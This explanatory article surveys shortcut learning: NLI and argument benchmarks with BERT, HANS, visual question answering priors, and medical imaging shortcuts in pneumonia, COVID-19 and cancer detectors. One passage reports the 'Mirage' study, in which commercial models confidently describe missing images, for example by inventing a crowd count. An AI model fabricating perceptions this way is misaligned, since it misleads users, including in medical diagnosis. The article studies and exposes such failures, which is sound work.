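A high score from one sentence doesn't always indicate a flaw in the data. In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses are sentences such as "Mr. Falls was sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". The hypothesis-only network scored 86.6% on this dataset, above the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6%). But anyone who knows what a campaign is could also judge the second example without reading the other sentence, and Poliak and colleagues treat such world knowledge as a different kind of bias from a giveaway word.

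A hypothesis-only classifier can score well even if networks given both sentences use the premise, just as a network trained only on backgrounds can score well even if ordinary networks don't rely on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

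These scores suggest that such models rely on the cues less heavily than Gururangan and colleagues concluded. The cues are always right in the easy set and always wrong in the hard set, so the 21-point gap corresponds to about 21% reliance by the calculation used earlier for the mixed network. The true figure may be lower if the hard examples are also harder for other reasons, or higher if the networks use cues in the hypothesis that a simple classifier misses.

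Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably remove the cues. If an engineer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a new cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

### An argument test and its mirror image

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is a benchmark that happened to allow almost exact balancing. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, unstated assumptions that connect the reason to a claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all do, would support the opposite claim. The system has to pick the correct warrant, so guessing scores 50%.

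Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on this task. BERT learns from a large body of unlabelled text, and engineers then fine-tune it (train it further) on a particular task. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task, and the median run scored 71%. Niven and Kao found BERT's performance surprising because the items don't supply the necessary world knowledge, such as how web redirects relate to monopolies.

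Niven and Kao then looked for words that appear in one warrant but not the other. The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of all items, and picking the warrant that contained it was right in 61% of those. In the test set, this worked only 52% of the time. A rule that used "not" and guessed elsewhere would score about 52% on the test, so the word can't explain BERT's 77% by itself. Niven and Kao describe it as one of many cues, along with "is", "do", "are" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did.

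Niven and Kao next trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the argument that the warrants were supposed to support. The best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, and Niven and Kao added both gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This sum is weak evidence because it uses only the best runs. The median fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added. The 71% from warrants alone is still strong evidence that most of BERT's success didn't require the argument.

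For their decisive test, Niven and Kao made a second version of each item by negating the claim and swapping which warrant was correct. They could do this because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim. In the mirrored Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. The new dataset contained both versions, so each warrant is correct once and incorrect once. A rule based only on the warrants therefore gets exactly half of the items right, however subtle its cues.

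BERT scored at most 53% on the mirrored test set, with a median of about 50%. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain these scores, because most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

This conclusion fits the scores, but the experiment doesn't show that BERT could have learned the task from data without the cues. The training set had only 1,210 items. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, reports that adding the mirrored items to the training set left its neural models no better than guessing. Niven and Kao mention that BERT beat chance after training on negated items, but they attribute this to other cues that combine claims and warrants. Perhaps BERT used the shortcut because it could learn nothing else from so little data.

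### Three rules of thumb for inference

Researchers showed that BERT used a shortcut on natural language inference (NLI) and that it could learn something better. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI followed three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a network labels a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it.

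Training on MultiNLI favors these rules. Among the training examples where the lexical overlap heuristic applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, a bias strength of 89%. The bias strength is about 95% for each of the narrower rules. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A network can classify those correctly by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, while still using the heuristic on other examples.

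McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. For each heuristic, HANS contains 5,000 pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and 5,000 where it gives the wrong one. They tested a BERT model that scored 84% on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy when the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
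| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. The last column is a reversed test. BERT averaged about 55% across all six groups, which looks like guessing, but it was following a rule almost consistently.

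The premise of every HANS pair contains all the words of the hypothesis, so a network that answered "entailment" to every short, artificial sentence would produce similar scores. BERT's 84% on MultiNLI shows that it doesn't do this on ordinary text, but it could still do so on the HANS templates. Difficulty is a less likely explanation, since three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and they did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from the heuristics.

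McCoy and colleagues then enlarged the MultiNLI training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, and its score on MultiNLI didn't fall. BERT could therefore learn the right answers when the training data made the heuristics unreliable, which the argument task had not shown.

It is less clear how much syntax BERT learned this way. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT still did well on a few of them, scoring 84%, up from 8%, on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors". But it fell from 100% to 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, probably because the added data still included passive sentences that don't, and BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate set of sentences about comparisons, its accuracy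 on examples where word overlap misleads rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### The same training, a hundred times

The 2019 scores came from one trained network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All runs used the same pretrained weights and data, and differed only in the final classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

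On MultiNLI, the 100 networks all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. On pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied less on pairs where the other two heuristics mislead, from 1% to 14% for subsequences and from 3% to 24% for constituents.

The 16% in the table was a somewhat unlucky result, and a comparison of two training methods on HANS means little if it uses one run of each. But even the best of the 100 BERT runs was barely above chance on the misleading overlap pairs, so no run had learned the intended rule across the whole group.

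McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally attractive minima, so small chance differences in training determine which one a network reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks, which *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises, supports part of this account. The networks that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss, meaning that moving from the weights of one kind to those of the other requires passing through weights with a higher loss.

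These HANS scores are all for BERT, and newer models may do better. A high score from a recent model would be hard to interpret, because HANS and its templates have been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training text. New data gives a cleaner comparison. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of hypotheses that people wrote to fool existing models, and hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on it. RoBERTa, a stronger 2019 successor to BERT, was not much better than a hypothesis-only model in the last two of the dataset's three rounds. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the test. The training data were evidently usable, since a RoBERTa model trained only on them scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

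### Answering without looking

Visual question answering, in which a system receives an image and a question about it, has the same weakness. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can often answer them without using the image. Researchers call such regularities language priors and measure them with a "blind" model that receives only the question.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". It redistributes the questions of an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Every existing model tested lost a lot of accuracy, and the simplest one that used images lost the most. Neural module networks also lost accuracy, although they assemble a separate network for each question from small parts and should therefore depend less on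 memorised answers. The researchers suspected that these networks could still learn the priors through an extra component that encodes the whole question.

A stacked attention network, which searches the image repeatedly for relevant parts, beat the neural module network on the original split but lost to it on VQA-CP, as would be expected if it relied more on shortcuts.

Large commercial models still answer many questions about images when no image is provided. In the Stanford University preprint *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. They sent the questions without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. For example, when asked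 to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people in the image.

The researchers call this a mirage. The rate was lower in the companies' chat applications than through the programming interfaces, but most of that difference disappeared when the prompt included a line saying that the message had one attachment. The researchers included such a line when they asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical categories. Its answers leaned towards serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attack. That tendency matters if an upload fails unnoticed, but in this test the prompt had falsely told the model that there was an attachment.

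Answering correctly without an image is a different failure from inventing one. To measure it, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and reported that accuracy without images was on average 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. These ratios somewhat overstate how much the models can answer from the text, because guessing alone earns points on multiple-choice questions. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. If the 20% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, the ratio falls to 57%.

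Asadi and colleagues also proposed a way to clean a benchmark. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without the image, then tested the models with images on the remaining questions, about a quarter of each benchmark. The table gives the scores of two of the models. MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

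| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

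These figures don't fit one of the preprint's main claims, that in every case the models' score without images was higher than the number of points they gained with images. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them.

The cleaned scores also need care, because removing the questions that models can answer from the text alone leaves many whose text points to a wrong answer. The cleaned benchmark is therefore partly a reversed test, like the hard examples of Gururangan and colleagues. That may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below 20% on MicroVQA, although only 240 questions remained. On MMMU-Pro, both models still answered more than two thirds of the remaining questions correctly, which they could hardly have done without using the images. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that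 the models never use images.

They also repeated the single-input test in its original form. They fine-tuned a small text-only model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than the large commercial models and more than 10% higher than the average radiologist. The comparison favours the small model, because neither the radiologists nor the commercial models had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. But it shows that a model can get a top score on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

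To find questions that can be answered without the image, makers of benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This can underestimate how well the model does from the text alone, so it may miss some of those questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues used such a prompt than when they left the image out without comment. They infer that the model works in two different modes and uses more hidden cues when it behaves as if an image were present, but they didn't examine its internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis.

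A follow-up, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), traces the behaviour to the training loss, which hardly favours a model that uses the image when the question already largely determines the answer. Across ten domains, 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five commercial models, including by lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

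## Scanner marks and other shortcuts in medical AI, 2018 to 2026

The text-only model that outscored radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark used cues in the questions. X-rays also contain cues, because hospitals use different machines, image processing, and metal letters to mark the patient's left or right side. Some hospitals also have much sicker patients than others, so if researchers pool images from a hospital with many pneumonia patients and one with few, anything that identifies the hospital predicts pneumonia.

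A poor network can still have high accuracy when most patients are healthy, as in the earlier example, so medical researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. A network gives each image a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which the result is positive. With a lower threshold, the network detects more sick patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold.

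The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. If the scores are unrelated to the disease, the sick patient ranks higher half the time, so chance level is 0.5 however rare the disease is. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and an AUC below 0.5 means healthy patients tend to get higher scores.

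### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But its labels were also more liberal, because the software that processed its radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

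A convolutional network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal side markers were a strong cue, but hiding them would probably not have helped much. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

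They then trained networks to detect pneumonia. The table gives the AUC of each one on new patients.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test but 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as patients at either training hospital. The drop in Indiana reflects an inflated pooled score rather than a loss of skill at the new site.

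Pooling inflates the AUC because most comparisons are then between a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and one without it at the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. About 92% of the patients with pneumonia in that test were at Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it were at the NIH. Because the rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of those two percentages.

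Even so, a score of 0.931 doesn't prove that the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's images still scored 0.862 on the pooled test. It may have done so because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, or because it had learned that portable scans go with pneumonia.

In a controlled experiment, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

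| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, the network scored almost the same inside and outside its training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the pooled test, whichever hospital had more cases. In the first row, a rule that used only the hospital would score about 0.76, and the balanced network scored 0.739 without using the hospital as a clue. The score of 0.899 therefore suggests that the network combined the hospital with other evidence.

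The Indiana scores also fell as the rates diverged, so the hospital cue may have made the networks worse at recognising the disease. This finding is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department on every test image, and portable scans showed pneumonia more often in the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

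### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that identified the source had a bias strength of 100%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positives came from a collection of 408 images from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays. A second dataset combined separate collections of positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain.

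Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If 0.5 is chance, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would be a loss of half. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on their own sources and poorly on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region.

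DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap in simpler models, so the size of the network wasn't the cause. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tried this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and the published images might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models with small variations, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

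To find the cues, the team first computed heatmaps like those that had exposed the source tag on the horse pictures. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, printed arrows and the edges of the image. The team then trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into images that would pass for positive ones, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which fits the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually classified the altered images differently, so they were using something the generative networks had changed, though this test can't show which change mattered.

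DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to separate the cues. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four of these raised the negative image's odds by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700 times. These figures are for individual images, so they show how strongly a cue can influence the detector's answer but not how often it decides the answer.

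DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance had disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at a new hospital almost as well as at the old one, which would help them predict COVID-19 if more men than women test positive at both. The researchers didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such cues, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, wrote that the models ignored clinically significant signs, which is too strong because the heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs.

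### Why the fall is usually partial

Models in these studies rarely fall to chance. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) covered 13 clinical datasets from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart recordings and discharge summaries. Ordinary testing overestimated accuracy at external sites by an average of 20%. The researchers attributed this to models learning shortcuts from the way hospitals had acquired the data.

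One reason is that medical networks usually mix the shortcut with real signs of disease, as in the earlier calculation for partial reliance. Another is that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the patients in a test come from one new hospital, a cue that identifies the hospital raises or lowers all their scores alike, so it stops helping but doesn't push the ranking below chance. The cue can still do harm, because a threshold chosen at the old hospital may now flag far too many patients or too few. The NIH network, for instance, was poorly calibrated at Mount Sinai, meaning its predicted probabilities didn't match the actual rate of pneumonia.

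The new hospital may also share part of the old bias, and an external test can't expose a shortcut that works at both sites. Many hospitals use portable scanners for very ill patients, so a network that associates portable scans with pneumonia may do well in all of them. Doctors also choose how to scan a patient based on what they suspect. For example, patients with suspected interstitial lung disease may get a special imaging protocol while others get a general one.

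Medical images contain a lot of information unrelated to the diagnosis. Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans. It did so with "moderate accuracy", according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language people use about AI. A knee joint presumably shows no sign of whether someone eats refried beans, so this task has no core feature. The network probably used traces of the patient's background, or of the clinic and its equipment, that correlate with diet. The heatmaps were misleading because they highlighted parts of the knee as though they were relevant.

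### Cancer biomarkers and stratified testing

Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour under a microscope, and researchers have trained networks to predict a tumour's genetic features from images of these slices. Such a prediction costs less than a molecular test and could help doctors choose a treatment. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood, Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. They found that networks often relied on features that accompany the one they were meant to detect.

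*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, gives BRAF gene mutations as an example. These often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour can't repair certain DNA copying errors. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation by recognising MSI, but it will then be wrong about tumours that have only one of the two.

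Stratified testing can expose such a shortcut. Researchers divide the test patients into groups so that the suspected cue is the same for everyone in a group, and measure performance in each one. A network that recognised only MSI would score about 0.5 among patients who all have MSI, because MSI could not distinguish those with the mutation from those without. In the pneumonia study, the separate scores for Mount Sinai and the NIH tested for the hospital cue in the same way. The method needs no new data, but the groups can be small, and researchers have to suspect the cue first.

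According to the university, accuracy fell substantially within such groups, for example among high-grade breast cancers or MSI-positive tumours. This fall alone doesn't show that a network learned nothing about the biomarker. High-grade tumours may look alike, which would make the task harder. And if a mutation changes a tumour's grade, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the mutation's real effect.

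Researchers at the university also compared the networks with the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign by looking at the slide. For certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80% and grade alone about 75%, so the networks improved on grade by only about five points. This comparison is useful even if nobody can tell which features the networks used.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, concluded that ordinary slides contain hidden molecular information that networks can extract. The two conclusions are compatible. A slide that shows MSI does carry information about BRAF, but a good overall score doesn't show whether the network found any sign of the mutation itself. Networks can also perform poorly on slides from other laboratories.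 *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) lists staining, scanner optics, image compression and slice thickness among the causes.

### Auditing the dataset

A hospital can also look for likely shortcuts before it trains a network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called G-AUDIT. It checks every recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the size of the image, for two properties, and an attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has both.

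The first is utility, the amount of information that the attribute A gives about the label Y. The researchers measure it as mutual information,

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. They scale it so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. The second is detectability, which shows whether a network could work out the attribute from the input. To measure it, they train a separate network to predict the attribute and calculate how much information its predictions give about the true values, using only inputs that were held out of its training.

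The label can distort the second measurement. If older patients have cancer more often, a network could partly guess a patient's age by recognising cancer, even if the image showed no other sign of age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute predictors for malignant and benign cases when the disease affects the image.

They tested G-AUDIT on 25,331 images of skin lesions. The table shows some of the attributes.

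| Attribute | Utility for predicting malignancy | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image size probably indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover each image's original height, much as other networks identified photo collections by traces of resizing.

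A utility of 0.05 is small, equivalent to a bias strength of about 63% for an attribute with two values and two equally common classes. To test how much harm such a weak bias could do, the researchers added a visible artificial mark to the images, with about the same utility as the real attributes. They trained networks on these images and tested them on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real cue is harder to detect than the mark and is unlikely to reverse completely at another clinic.

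The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes that the researchers checked for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive care records, one highly detectable attribute was a missing temperature reading.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* claims that G-AUDIT would automatically find known cases such as the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. But the audit can only test attributes recorded in the dataset, so it could find the drains only if the dataset records which patients have one. The printed arrows in the COVID-19 images might not have been recorded. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible artificial marks, but the researchers had added the marks themselves and knew which images had them.

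### When a correlated sign is good evidence

Doctors routinely use correlated signs, so a model's reliance on one isn't always a fault. Drenkow and colleagues accept that an attribute with high utility and high detectability can still be a useful feature if it is causally relevant to the disease, and that someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is.

Whether a feature is useful depends on what the prediction is for. A chest drain is strong evidence that a patient has had a collapsed lung, because doctors insert it to treat one, but it doesn't help find the patients who still need treatment. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that relied on drains could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Such a network might still pass tests at many hospitals, since they all treat collapsed lungs the same way.

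A sign can also be valid but redundant. If a doctor already knows that a patient is too ill to leave the ward, the doctor learns nothing new from a network that raises the probability of pneumonia because the scan is portable, and may even count the same evidence twice. The comparison with tumour grade tests directly for this redundancy.

MSI can legitimately be used as a clue to a BRAF mutation when deciding which patients should have a molecular test first, provided the two occur together about as often in the new patients as in the training data. The University of Warwick therefore accepts networks that rely on such clues for research, screening and triage, but not as replacements for the molecular test, because a treatment aimed at the mutation depends on whether the patient's tumour has it.

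## Controlled experiments: networks prefer the simplest feature, 2020 to 2026

Nobody can list every feature in an X-ray or a photograph. It is also hard to tell how well each feature predicts the label, or whether a network could have learned the intended one from the same data. From 2020, several groups therefore built datasets from features they designed. They could set how often each feature agreed with the label, randomise one feature without changing the others, and train a network on any feature alone to check that it was learnable. However, artificial features may differ far more in how hard they are to learn than the features of real images do.

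### Lines, slabs and stacked pictures

The most extreme results come from Shah and colleagues, who devised the randomisation test described earlier. They defined one feature as simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

Their simplest feature is a single number between −1 and 1 that is positive for one class and negative for the other, with a gap around zero. They call this feature linear because one cut at zero separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along the range. With three slabs, one class has the middle band and the other has both ends, so separating them takes two cuts. Five slabs need four cuts, and seven need six. Like the linear feature, every slab feature completely determines the label.

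In the main dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on 50,000 examples, then randomised one kind of feature at a time and measured the AUC. This AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, a different curve from the one in the medical studies, but chance level is still 0.5 because the two classes are equally common.

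Randomising the linear feature cut the AUC to about 0.5. Randomising all 49 slab features left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the networks' raw output scores. The result was the same with 249 slab features and a single linear one. In another dataset, where the simplest feature had five slabs and the rest had seven, the networks relied only on the five-slab feature, so they favoured the simplest feature even when it wasn't linear.

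The networks could have learned the slabs. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the regularisation or the scale of the random starting weights did not change the outcome.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pictures. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit with a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. They trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images. Randomising the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while randomising the photographs left it at 1.00. The result held for three different choices of digits and vehicles. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four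 networks, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on them alone.

They also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. With enough examples, a small, fixed number of gradient steps brings the error on new data close to zero. By then, the weights on the linear feature are far larger than those on the slab feature, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

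The network favors the linear feature here because every example pushes that feature's weight in a consistent direction. The examples push a slab weight up about as often as down, since one class has the value 0 on the slab feature and the other has −1 as often as +1. The theorem covers only the start of training on one artificial dataset, and later theorems on training dynamics treat more general cases.

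### When the simple feature is the worse one

These results don't yet show that training produced a bad solution. The digits gave 100% accuracy and the photographs only about 95%, so a network limited to one half of the image would do better with the digits. Even in the slab data, where both kinds of feature were perfectly predictive, relying on the linear one did not lower accuracy on an i.i.d. test.

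Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple, linear feature less accurate by moving it into the gap between the classes in a tenth of the examples, where it carried no information. A rule that used only this feature could score at most 95%, because it would guess on that tenth and be right half the time. The other 49 features had seven slabs each and still determined the label completely.

They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the network that did best on validation data. These networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, but only 49.7% to 49.8% when the researchers randomised the linear feature. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when the linear feature was left out of the data, so adding this easier but less reliable feature had lowered accuracy by about five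 points.

The training accuracy, between 98.4% and 99.9%, helps to explain how this happened. The linear feature alone allows only 95%, and the networks did not use the slabs, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. No general rule could classify about 4,000 of the training examples without a slab feature, yet the networks still did not learn to use the slabs.

A network that used the slabs would have scored five points higher on an i.i.d. test, but training never produced one. This differs from the usual failure, in which the shortcut does at least as well as the intended rule on that test. An engineer who saw 95% on a real task could easily mistake it for the limit of what the data allowed.

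### Predictivity and availability

In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen measured how reliable an easy feature must be for a network to prefer it to a hard one. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The second half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, a rule in which no single digit correlates with the label. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied the easy feature's rate of agreement, called its predictivity, from 50% to 100%, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples.

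When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network shifted towards it. By the time the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, even though the hard feature was more predictive. This preference was weaker than in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the harder features altogether, but their easy feature was also much more reliable.

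Hermann and Lampinen also made images in which two of three properties (shape, texture and colour) predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour most strongly, then shape, then texture. A simple classifier that read these properties from an untrained network was also most accurate for colour and least accurate for texture, so engineers may be able to predict a network's preference before training it.

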